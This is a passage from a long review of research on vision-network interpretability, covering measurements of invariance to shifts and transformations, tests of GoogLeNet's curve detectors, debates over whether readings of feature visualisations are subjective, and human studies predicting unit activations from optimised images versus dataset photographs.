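|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 54% | 55% | 99% | 44% |
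| Conv2 | 51% | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| Conv3 | 62% | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| Conv4 | 89% | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| Conv5 | 99.6% | 18% | 98% | 22% |

Invariance to horizontal flips and shrinking was highest in the last two layers, apart from the high figure for shrinking in Conv1. Invariance to vertical flips and rotation did not increase with depth in the same way. So whether invariance increases with depth depends on the transformation, and a single figure for "invariance" would not show this.

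The word "invariant" also has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere. Because the map moves the activations first, a channel counts as invariant to a flip if it produces the same pattern in mirror image, although its individual neurons may respond quite differently. This may explain why shrinking the photographs raised AlexNet's error from 43% to 61%, even though Lenc and Vedaldi describe the network as invariant to shrinking and 98% of its Conv5 channels pass their test. The maps reduced the error to between 45% and 50%.

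### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a network's label changes when a photograph moves by a single pixel. They used six trained networks, 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and four procedures:

1. Cut a random square from the photograph, enlarge or reduce it to the network's input size, then move the square by one pixel.
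2. Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it on a black background, and move it by one pixel.
3. Do the same, but fill the background with colours blended from the photograph.
4. Keep the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel.

People can't see the difference between the two images in a pair. For five of the networks, the label changed in 5% to 14% of cases with the first procedure and 11% to 29% with the second. Every photograph was shifted in the same way, so these rates are for an ordinary shift rather than one chosen to mislead the network.

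The main architectural cause is stride, as in Zhang's example of pooling. The strides in one of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, multiply to 60, so its architecture guarantees exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts (60 × 60). Zhang's remedy is to blur each map before discarding positions. Azulay and Weiss show why this isn't enough, with an example that goes roughly as follows:

| Step | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
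|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur with weights 1 4 6 4 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every other position | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Subtract 5, replace negatives with 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |

After the third step both rows still add up to 8, so a final average over positions would be the same for both. The cut-off at zero then makes the sums 0 and 1. In blurred versions of the networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time when the photograph was small. A network with no strides was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as one with them, but it needed so much computation that Azulay and Weiss could train it only on very small images.

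Training with random crops teaches the missing invariance, but mostly for images like those in the training set. Azulay and Weiss scored each photograph by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in that set. A shift almost never changed the network's label for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so a network can do well in training without learning to recognise a small dog in a corner. An invariance score for a unit likewise applies only to the kind of image used to measure it.

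Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label in fewer than 5% of cases for early layers, and more often for deeper ones. Goodfellow and colleagues measured single neurons instead, so their seemingly opposite result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. Early layers are close to equivariant, so a classifier trained on the whole layer can probably compensate for a shift even though single neurons are sensitive to it.

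### Recent measurements

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images even in large, newer models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Some networks are designed to withstand cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Realistic shifts, which bring new pixels into view, could still mislead these networks 11% of the time. Cyclic tests can therefore make a network look more robust than it would be with a moving camera. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that a standard vision transformer gave the same label after 84% of random cyclic shifts, and a redesigned version after 99%.

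*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images in which a nuisance, a change that should not affect the label, gets gradually stronger. The base-sized version of ConvNeXt, one of the most widely used newer convolutional networks, was right 93% of the time without the nuisance, 92% at a strength of 1 and 79% at 2.5. ConvNeXt V2's accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Plotting accuracy against strength shows where a network's tolerance ends, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot do.

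*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) is one of two methods from 2026 that examine a network's activations without assuming how transformations should change them. It compares a layer's maps for a set of images with its maps for slightly rotated, shifted and scaled copies. The equivariance score is high if the activations at some combination of positions in one set of maps predict those at some combination in the other. The invariance score is high only if the positions are also the same. In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, and invariance was still only 0.14 in the last layer. In EfficientNet-B0, invariance reached 0.28. Training a smaller ResNet on transformed images raised both scores in its deepest layer, invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62, so one can increase without the other decreasing.

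A perfectly invariant layer would score 1, so these figures are low. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, applied the same invariance score to pairs of unrelated images and got 0.08. They used a different network, so this is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that ResNet-101's last layer is close to having no measurable invariance of this kind.

Schlesinger and colleagues also show that a measure can mislead if it assumes too much about how the output should change. For example, without the cut-off at zero, the filter −1, +1 gives 0 0 1 0 0 for the row 0 0 0 1 1 1, and 0 0 −1 0 0 for the same row turned by 180°. A test that expects the output only to turn with the input reports a large error, although only the sign has changed. Their own measure checks whether a transformation preserves the similarities among images. If a layer's activations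 for images A and B were alike before all the images were rotated, and those for A and C were not, the same should be true afterwards. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, under a fairly mild assumption about how the activations can change, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it. Training on rotated images raised the final layer's score on most of their tasks, though not on adding colour to photographs.

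Rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90° requires estimating values between pixels, which blurs the image slightly and could make a network seem less equivariant than it is. To check for this, they compared raw pixels with their rotated copies, without any network, and the score fell short of 1 by only about 0.0001. The largest shortfalls in their networks were between 0.04 and 0.51, so blurring can't explain them.

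Most of this recent work measures whole layers or final outputs, so it cannot confirm or refute someone's interpretation of a picture made for a particular channel.

### Testing the curve detectors

The most thorough check of such a reading concerns ten channels in a layer called mixed3b of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. The optimised images for these channels show curves, each channel with its own orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, set out to persuade sceptics that the channels really do detect curves. They divided this into four claims:

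- Causality: the curve itself raises the activation, and not something that usually accompanies curves.
- Generality: the channel responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the channel has no other meaningful function.
- Family: the channels together cover every orientation.

To test generality, the researchers drew curves by computer and varied the orientation and radius. The drawings raised a channel's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Each channel responded only near its own orientation, but did so across a wide range of radii. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference. The researchers also drew angles, to check whether the channels responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the responses grew as the researchers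 rounded the corner.

Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of the drawn curves could alter the activation by several standard deviations. The channels' tolerance of different curves is therefore real but uneven, much like the networks' tolerance of shifts.

To test the family claim, they rotated photographs that excited one channel and plotted the activations of all ten, which gives a tuning curve for each. As one channel's response faded, its neighbour's rose. None of these channels is invariant to rotation, but as a group they are roughly equivariant, because rotating the image moves the activity from one channel to the next. Lenc and Vedaldi's maps exploit this kind of predictable change. The tuning curves also left two wide gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the test on the features of a sparse autoencoder and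 found curve detectors that fill such gaps.

Purity is harder to establish, because it concerns everything else the channel might respond to. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the channel. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves. Weak activations, which are far more common, often came from patches he had labelled unrelated. When activations were weighted by both size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's activation.

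That leaves 45% to explain. When Cammarata and colleagues visualised what had activated the channel in the unrelated patches, they saw faint curves in many of them, and suggested that the channel was better than a person at finding curves. They may be right, but they made this correction by eye too, and they expected to see curves. One person, an author of the study, also assigned all the labels. A second labeller who didn't know the hypothesis would have made this part of the evidence much stronger.

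The network's weights provide a check that does not depend on choosing images. Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In* that each curve detector has strong positive connections from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the shape of the curve. Later layers use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals. They found no sign of a second function in the weights, although they couldn't explain many small weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built replacement curve detectors by setting the weights by hand. On the drawn curves, the replacements responded approximately as the originals did across a range of orientations and radii, but they did not tolerate changes of colour and texture as the originals do. The researchers therefore understood the channels' selectivity well enough to rebuild it, but did not reproduce all of their invariance.

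The pictures alone would have supported some of the four claims much better than others. They are good evidence for causality, because searches that started from noise kept producing curves. They are also some evidence for purity, because the images still showed curves when a diversity term rewarded differences between them. But they show nothing about the weak activations, which are the source of most of the doubt. The ten pictures suggest a family, but they don't show how much its members overlap or where the gaps are.

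The channel slightly prefers a change of colour at the boundary of a curve, but the drawings show that it also responds to curves without one. The pictures could therefore mislead readers about how general its response is. They show vivid, contrasting colours on the two sides of each curve, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the channel needs colour.

### What a chosen test can miss

Measuring invariance with a chosen transformation gives a number that other researchers can reproduce. The number depends on choices such as the threshold, the size of the shift and the photographs, but researchers can record these choices and change them. A description of a feature visualisation is much harder to check this way.

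The test finds only the invariances researchers thought to look for. Testing everything is impractical, because ten properties with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Researchers therefore vary one or two properties at a time, and can miss a tolerance that appears only when particular properties change together.

Looking at pictures can suggest what to test. GoogLeNet has channels that respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues did not expect this feature and at first found it confusing. A standard set of shifts and rotations would probably not have tested for it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports how they then tested their description of it with drawn images and tuning curves. Cadena and colleagues likewise devised their two indices only after noticing texture and shape detectors in their sets of images.

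Pictures can also correct the interpretation of a test. When Cammarata and colleagues tested channel 406 of the next layer with their drawn curves, it appeared to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans viewed at a slant. The researchers decided that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and gave this as an example of how interpretation can be subjective.

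## The objection that readings of the pictures are subjective

The problem that Cammarata and colleagues noticed with channel 406 is one that critics see in feature visualisation in general. The critics' objection combines four claims, and some could be true without the others:

- The people who make the pictures choose the regulariser, the threshold and the units to display, and these choices shape what the pictures show.
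- Different viewers describe the same picture differently.
- The descriptions are usually too loose for any result to prove them wrong.
- Nobody measures how good a description is.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) state the objection most fully, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They value intuition as a first step, but argue that researchers too often stop there. A striking picture can make researchers feel strongly that they understand the network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it, so they advise researchers to be more sceptical of pictures that feel more intuitive.

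Their best evidence concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. They cite a 2018 study in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps had looked sensible largely because they traced edges, which people notice anyway. Feature visualisation is a different method, and Cadena and colleagues found a clear difference between VGG-19 and a copy with random weights. Still, the saliency result shows that a picture looking right to a person is weak evidence that it reflects what the network learned.

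### The choices of the people who make the pictures

The claim about choices is true. Cadena and colleagues, for example, set both the strength of their regulariser and their activation threshold by eye. A constraint can even determine the whole picture, as one can see from an example that Leavitt and Morcos take from Huszár (2017), in which a neuron that responds to random noise has a plain grey square as its preferred image. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, xᵢ is the difference between pixel i and mid-grey, and the activation is

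f(x) = −½ Σ xᵢ².

Apart from a constant, this is the log probability of the image if each pixel varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum is at x = 0, which is plain grey. Actual noise looks nothing like plain grey, and its distance from it, ‖x‖, is nearly always between 98 and 102. If the researcher fixes ‖x‖ at 100, much as Erhan and colleagues fixed the size of their images, every permitted image has the same activation. A search that starts from noise then stays at its starting point, and the picture looks like static. The same neuron can therefore produce a blank square or static, depending on a constraint that isn't visible in the finished picture.

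The picture depends on the choice of regulariser, but it isn't a matter of taste, because anyone who uses the same regulariser gets the same kind of picture. Researchers can report such choices, and Cadena and colleagues published their code. Researchers can also repeat the search with other regularisers and keep only the parts of the description that still hold.

Readers have more trouble checking how researchers chose which units to display. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, attribute this concern to the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte (2015), among others. He warned that researchers had picked units that fitted an expectation that units are interpretable, and that such units might be exceptions. He also thought that a label such as "face detector" can help intuition but make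 a unit seem more categorical than it is.

The concern about selection has good answers. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix with pictures for every channel in GoogLeNet, so readers can see those the article leaves out. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between hand-picked and random units in how well the pictures helped people predict activations. Researchers can also select units by a fixed rule, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did for sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They drew one photograph at random from each of 559 broad categories and, for each model, took the three features that mattered most to its classification of each photograph.

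### Whether viewers agree

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely people's descriptions of a feature agree. Participants saw an optimised image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language model converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between the lists for each feature. Identical descriptions would score 1. The median was 0.52 for the best model and 0.43 for the worst, a vision transformer called DINOv2. These figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures of agreement, because descriptions of unrelated features would probably also score above zero.

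People's confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their descriptions. DINOv2 received the highest average confidence, 3.68, although its descriptions agreed least and fitted the photographs second worst. The comparison covers only six models, so it gives reason to be cautious about confidence ratings but doesn't establish a general rule.

Viewers do differ, and even when they agree, they can be wrong. Most people who saw only the first optimised image of GoogLeNet's fur channel would probably have agreed that it showed the top of a dog's head. Similar wording can also hide a disagreement about invariance. "Dog fur" and "the fur of a dog lying down" would probably get similar lists of numbers, but only the second implies that pose matters.

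People sometimes disagree about a picture because the unit itself responds to several features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that four images generated for the same neuron often emphasise different textures or fragments of objects, probably because the neuron mixes several factors. Two people who describe such a polysemantic unit differently may each be right about part of it.

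What viewers know beforehand also affects their readings. Görgün and colleagues point out that asking people how well a picture matches a given word is the most biased of their three tasks, because participants already know what to look for. They therefore also asked participants to describe pictures without any hint. A researcher who has already guessed what a unit detects has much the same problem as a participant given the word. The 2025 study *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes human interpretation as "the gold standard" for this work, but its researchers sensibly compared autoencoder features with raw neurons blind.

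More pictures of the same kind cannot settle every disagreement. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors, and no other men. A neuron that is active for all of them could detect doctors or men, and only a sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor can show which. Similarly, photographs of furry dogs cannot show whether a neuron detects fur or dogs.

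### Descriptions too loose to refute

*Feature Visualization* treated the spoon in the fur channel's dataset examples as support for the fur description. A critic could just as well treat it as evidence against that description, since spoons have no fur. The researchers had not said beforehand what would count as fur, so the photograph could not prove them wrong.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make such a claim more precise, using the example of whether a network needs neurons that are selective for particular features. They start with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how the network functions, which can't be tested because "foundation" is vague. A weak version predicts only that such neurons exist. A better one predicts that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy. Their strongest version predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves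 will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a prediction for what should happen if the network relies on combinations of neurons instead.

By this standard, "the unit responds to fur" is often a weak claim, because it may mean only that some furry images excite the unit, which the researcher has already seen. This fault is in the wording, so researchers can correct it. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to label neurons, includes an instruction to prefer a "specific and falsifiable" label over a broad or vague one. It also limits the label to three words, which leaves little room to say which variations the neuron tolerates.

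The problem extends beyond pictures. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think methods that intervene on a network's internal workings come closer to meeting these criteria than visualisations do, but find that many of these methods also fall short. An intervention may change several behaviours at once or work only on some inputs, and different features may seem to explain the same behaviour. Their examples come mostly from language models.

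### Whether anyone measures the quality of a description

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that most evaluations of interpretability relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this reasonable as a first test, since people are the ones who have to understand the explanation, but useless for comparing methods. They proposed three kinds of evaluation:

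- Application-grounded evaluation tests whether an explanation helps people with a real task, such as doctors making a diagnosis.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task that keeps the essentials of the real one.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula in place of people, preferably one that earlier experiments on people have validated.

The first kind is hard to apply to a single unit, because a researcher who only wants to understand the unit has no practical task for the explanation to improve. Simplified tasks suit a unit better, but they measure different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people which of two explanations is better, which probably favours attractive pictures. They also suggest forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output. For a unit, this would mean predicting its response to a new image, which is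 a much better test of a description.

The claim that nobody measures quality is less accurate now than it was in 2017. Colin and colleagues used CLIP, a network that compares text with images, to score how well each description matched the most active parts of the nine photographs. The six models' median scores ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong feature. However, the participant had just described these same photographs, so a high score does not show that the description fits other photographs. Descriptions that differ in precision can also get the same score. In one version of the scoring, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both got 0.312, although the researchers considered the longer description better.

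Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP has its own biases, and say that nobody can currently test free-form descriptions directly against the models. The second claim seems too pessimistic, because Lad and colleagues tested their descriptions on newly generated images, and the same approach should work for units in an artificial network.

A precise measurement can also fail to measure understanding. In a common forced-choice task, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which should have told participants very little. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could have done this by ruling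 out whichever new image resembled the weakly activating examples.

Judgements that a picture "looks interpretable" need a baseline. *Feature Visualization* reports that pictures made for random combinations of a layer's neurons often seem interpretable too, though less often than those for single neurons. An interpretable picture is therefore only modest evidence that the neuron it was made for has a meaning of its own.

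### Why claims about invariance are more exposed

The objection is much stronger against claims about invariance than against claims about selectivity. To say that a unit responds to fur, a viewer has to name something the pictures have in common, but to say that it does so whatever the pose, the viewer also has to decide which differences between the pictures don't matter. Any two pictures differ in many ways, and people tend to notice the differences they have words for, such as pose and colour.

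Suppose six pictures of fur vary in pose, colour, lighting, length of hair and background, with two possibilities for each. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and six pictures show at most six of them. A viewer who writes "fur, whatever the pose, colour or lighting" is predicting how the unit responds to the other combinations. The unit might respond to dark fur only when the light comes from the side, and a viewer might not be able to tell this from the six pictures.

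The 2025 study of vision transformers, for example, describes one feature as consistently detecting the foreheads of various animals despite differences in their appearance, and concludes that the network has learned general and abstract representations. The photographs may well show that the feature is active for several species, but they do not show which differences in appearance leave its activation about the same. The word "appearance" is also too vague to identify which differences the claim covers.

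Selectivity claims also have this problem to some degree. "Fur" covers long and short hair, wet and dry, black and white, so even "this unit detects fur" implies a good deal of invariance. However, one good counterexample would refute a broad invariance claim but not the narrower claim that fur can excite the unit.

It helps to list the features that excite a neuron separately from the properties that can vary without changing its response much, such as lighting, material or viewpoint. Lad and colleagues instructed their language model to do this, but it inferred both lists from captions of the neuron's most and least activating photographs. If the lighting differs among the most activating photographs, that suggests it doesn't matter, but confirming this requires changing the lighting while keeping everything else the same.

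### Interpretability as a natural science

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, gives the main defence of qualitative work. It describes interpretability as a young field that has not agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Some researchers want a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others want experiments on users. *Zoom In* proposes a third standard, taken from natural science, in which researchers study a network much as biologists study an organism and make claims that observations could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit, meaning a small group of connected units, should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. Claims that can be tested this rigorously cover only a tiny part of the network.

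*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* compares visualisation with early microscopy. According to the paper, scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published his drawings in *Micrographia*. Although "the discovery of cells was a qualitative research result", it changed biology.

The comparison with Hooke's drawings is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only numbers are scientific, but it is less helpful in deciding whether a particular picture is reliable. This is because Hooke drew things that were there whether or not he looked at them, whereas an optimised image exists only because someone ran a search with certain settings. Another historical example used in the same defence supports it better. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. The third, that they form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but he had stated it clearly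 enough for later biologists to discover the error.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, and some rely on drawn curves or hand-set weights rather than feature visualisation. They accept that all seven together cannot rule out a rare second cause of activation. *Feature Visualization* also says that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself and recommends combining it with other tools. Leavitt and Morcos could accept most of this, since they allow a picture to suggest a hypothesis that other methods then test. But they list work by Olah and colleagues among studies that base claims only on visualisation or qualitative properties, which is too harsh a description of the curve detector work.

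*Zoom In* gives less evidence for its claims about higher-level units. Olah and colleagues describe one unit as a dog-head detector that is invariant to pose, and consider its optimised image and dataset examples "already quite a strong argument". These images are strong evidence that the unit responds to dog heads, but weaker evidence that it is invariant to pose, because neither kind shows how much the activation changes as a head turns. *Zoom In* suggests rendering dog heads from a 3D model at different angles, but gives no results.

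### Testing "fur, whatever the pose"

That suggestion can be used to test the claim that the fur channel "detects fur, whatever the pose". A hypothetical test would use one neuron in the middle of the channel, since the channel's average can hide changes in single neurons. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' test, the neuron would count as firing if its activation exceeded a level that only 1% of random photographs reach.

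The test set consists of 40 furry animals, rendered from 3D models in the same light and against the same background. Each animal appears at 12 angles, 30° apart, always with fur at the centre of the receptive field. The researcher used none of these 480 images to write the description. The prediction is that the neuron fires for at least 80% of the animals at *every* angle.

An overall success rate would be too lenient. A neuron that fired for every animal at ten of the twelve angles, but for none at the two nearest the rear, would score 83% even though its response clearly depended on pose.

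The claim fails if the neuron fires for 24 or fewer of the 40 animals at any angle. If the neuron would fire for 80% of all such animals at every angle, and the 40 were a random sample, the claim would fail at one or more of the 12 angles less than 4% of the time. If the true share at one angle were only 50%, the claim would fail at that angle about 92% of the time. The researcher chooses the figure of 80% by judgement, but does so before seeing the results, and someone who prefers 90% can apply it to the same activations.

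Two further sets of images test whether "fur" is the right description. One shows the same animals in the same poses with smooth skin of the same colour. The other shows carpets, dry grass and similar textures.

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The neuron fires for 24 or fewer of the 40 furry animals at some angle | "whatever the pose" |
| It fires about as often for smooth-skinned animals as for furry ones | "fur", since shape or colour would be enough |
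| It fires about as often for carpets and grass as for fur | "fur", since the neuron would detect a broader kind of texture |

The researcher also has to check that the neuron responds to rendered fur as it does to real fur, by comparing its responses to rendered animals and to photographs of similar animals from the same angle. If it doesn't respond to rendered fur at any angle, the renderings may be the problem, and the researcher would need photographs of real animals taken from all 12 directions.

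## What people can predict from the pictures

Researchers in Tübingen have run three linked studies in which people used feature visualisations to predict a unit's response to new images, a task called forward simulation. In all three, people chose between two images, so guessing would be right half the time.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues showed people two photographs, one that activated a channel of GoogLeNet very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the one with the stronger activation. Participants also saw nine reference images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. They had unlimited time and learned after each answer whether they were right.

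The reference images were either optimised images or dataset examples. The researchers made the optimised images with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, including the diversity term, and used the average activation of the whole channel as the target. For the dataset examples, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the same average and took some from each end of the ranking. The two photographs in the question also came from the ends of the ranking. The researchers made the task easy because they wanted to know how much the pictures could help at best.

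Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first round. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with dataset examples, and were close to chance without reference images. They were also more confident with dataset examples, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

Borowski and colleagues then ran a second round with 23 people. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 people and showed each kind of image to half of them.

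| Round | People | Channels | Optimised images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 45 | 82% | 92% |
| Second, with nine images of each kind | 23 | 80 | 72% | 91% |
| Online | 260 | 9 | 65% | 84% |

People therefore learn something true about a channel from optimised images, but they learn more from photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a simple baseline. The 82% figure is the most favourable of the three. In the online version, accuracy with optimised images was only 15 points above guessing.

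### Experts, hand-picked channels and numbers of images

The second round included ten experts and 13 people with no knowledge of convolutional networks. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and experts who had worked with feature visualisation before were not clearly better than those who hadn't. A sample of 23 is too small to rule out a modest difference, but people evidently don't need training to read the pictures well enough for this task.

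Nine of the 45 channels in the first round looked particularly easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers analysed optimised images and dataset examples together (p = 0.035). Selecting such channels therefore probably makes published pictures look more informative than average, though the effect seems small.

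The number of images mattered more. People shown one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones were right 64% of the time with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 72% and 91% of the time, respectively. Extra photographs helped more than extra optimised images, perhaps because each photograph shows the feature in a new setting, while optimised images of one channel often look alike even with a diversity term.

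The weakly activating images also let people answer by elimination, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions. But dataset examples also did better in the versions without weakly activating images, so elimination can't be the only reason for their advantage.

### How intuitive the pictures seemed

Before the main task, Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found a set of optimised images as an explanation of photographs that activated the same channel. Participants answered on a slider from −100 to +100. They did this for three channels, one each from an early, a middle and a late layer, all chosen because they seemed easy to interpret.

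The ratings varied widely from person to person, and their average was about neutral. Participants in the second round rated the same channels again after many trials with feedback, and their ratings improved significantly for only one of the three. In interviews, people called some of the optimised images intuitive and said others matched no concept they knew. A few found the images exhausting, and four thought their first gut feeling about them was the most reliable.

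The people who disagreed about how intuitive the pictures were still predicted activations well above chance. Their disagreement supports the claim that viewers react to the same picture differently, but their predictions show that these reactions are a poor measure of what viewers can learn from it. Borowski and colleagues reported that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and could not say how the participants had done it, so a correct choice doesn't require a description that anyone could write down.

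People's confidence is a somewhat better guide to their accuracy when they have seen photographs than when they have seen optimised images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a later study of nine networks, found that for almost every network, people who had seen photographs from the dataset were more often right when they felt sure. For optimised images, this held for two networks at most.

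### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

The photographs people were asked about came from the same collection as the dataset examples, so the dataset examples may have had an advantage. Borowski and colleagues replied that natural images are the right test, because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on them. They added that supporters of optimised images usually consider freedom from the restrictions of real photographs a strength, because it should show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, optimised images should also help people predict how the unit responds to photographs.

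The first reply justifies the choice of task, but the task doesn't distinguish what activates the channel from what merely accompanies it. In the earlier example of an animal-face detector, a participant who thinks the channel detects grass will still usually pick the right photograph, because the animals so often stand on grass. Dataset examples show both the faces and the grass, and both help participants answer. An optimised image that showed only the face would represent the channel more accurately but could lead to a lower score.

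The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the dataset examples did. Borowski and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by stopping the optimisation as soon as the activations matched. The resulting images had little contrast and showed almost nothing recognisable, so there was no simple way to equalise the two conditions.

### Covering part of a photograph

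Zimmermann and colleagues designed the next study so that knowing about the grass would not help. They took one photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of it, each with a square covering a different part. Participants saw both versions and had to choose the one that activated the channel more.

If the channel detects animal faces, covering the face will lower its activation much more than covering the grass. Both versions come from the same photograph, so knowing that such photographs usually contain grass no longer helps. The participant has to know which part of the image the activation depends on. The task therefore directly tests the claim that optimised images isolate causes. If they do, and people can see those causes, people who have studied optimised images should choose better than people who have studied photographs.

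The square was 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the photograph's width, and had the average colour of the pixels it covered. The researchers tried every position and used the two that left the activation highest and lowest. They tested 18 channels of GoogLeNet, two from each of nine layers, with ten sets of photographs for each. Five groups of 50 people, recruited through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw different reference images:

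| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67–68% |
| Nine dataset examples, or five with four optimised images, or nine blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The groups that saw reference images all did better than the group that saw none, but did not differ significantly from each other. The two lead authors also took the test in every condition and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the paid participants, so a lack of effort or understanding among the participants can't explain the low scores.

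Even the small gain over 60% overstates how much the pictures helped. A person who knew nothing about the channel could have been right about 63% of the time, either by always choosing the version in which the main object was least covered or by always choosing the one in which the square covered the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. The pictures added about four points to that.

People also differed in their answers. The researchers measured how often pairs of people agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was never above 0.40, and people who had seen optimised images agreed relatively little with one another. The researchers suggest that people are more used to natural images and so take more similar information from them.

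These results are good evidence that people don't learn more about causes from optimised images than from photographs. They are weaker evidence about the images themselves, because an optimised image could show exactly what causes the activation and a viewer could still fail to find it in a cluttered photograph. The averages are also uncertain by three or four points, so either kind of image could have an advantage of perhaps five points. The square covers a sixth of the image, so it can hide both the cause and its surroundings. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that its fixed size and shape limit the precision of the test. People tended to do better when the activations for the two versions differed more.

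The 10-point advantage that dataset examples had in the first study disappeared here, as one would expect if it had come partly from knowing about things like the grass. But all the scores were so close to the baseline that a real difference would have been hard to detect.

### Nine networks

Both of these studies used GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel returned to the task with two different photographs and extended it to nine networks to find out whether units become easier to understand as networks grow. There was reason to expect this, since a larger network has more units and might not need to use one unit for several unrelated things.

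The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to the base-sized ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images, and most of the others on about one million. The researchers drew units at random from many layers of each network and had 30 people answer questions about each unit. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units from more than 1,900 people. Of these responses, 76,000 passed all the checks, which excluded people who answered too quickly, failed obvious questions or took part more than once.

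When shown dataset examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and people did worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. Overall scores did not improve with more weights or more training images, although in the two networks trained on 400 million images, the later layers were easier to interpret than the earlier ones.

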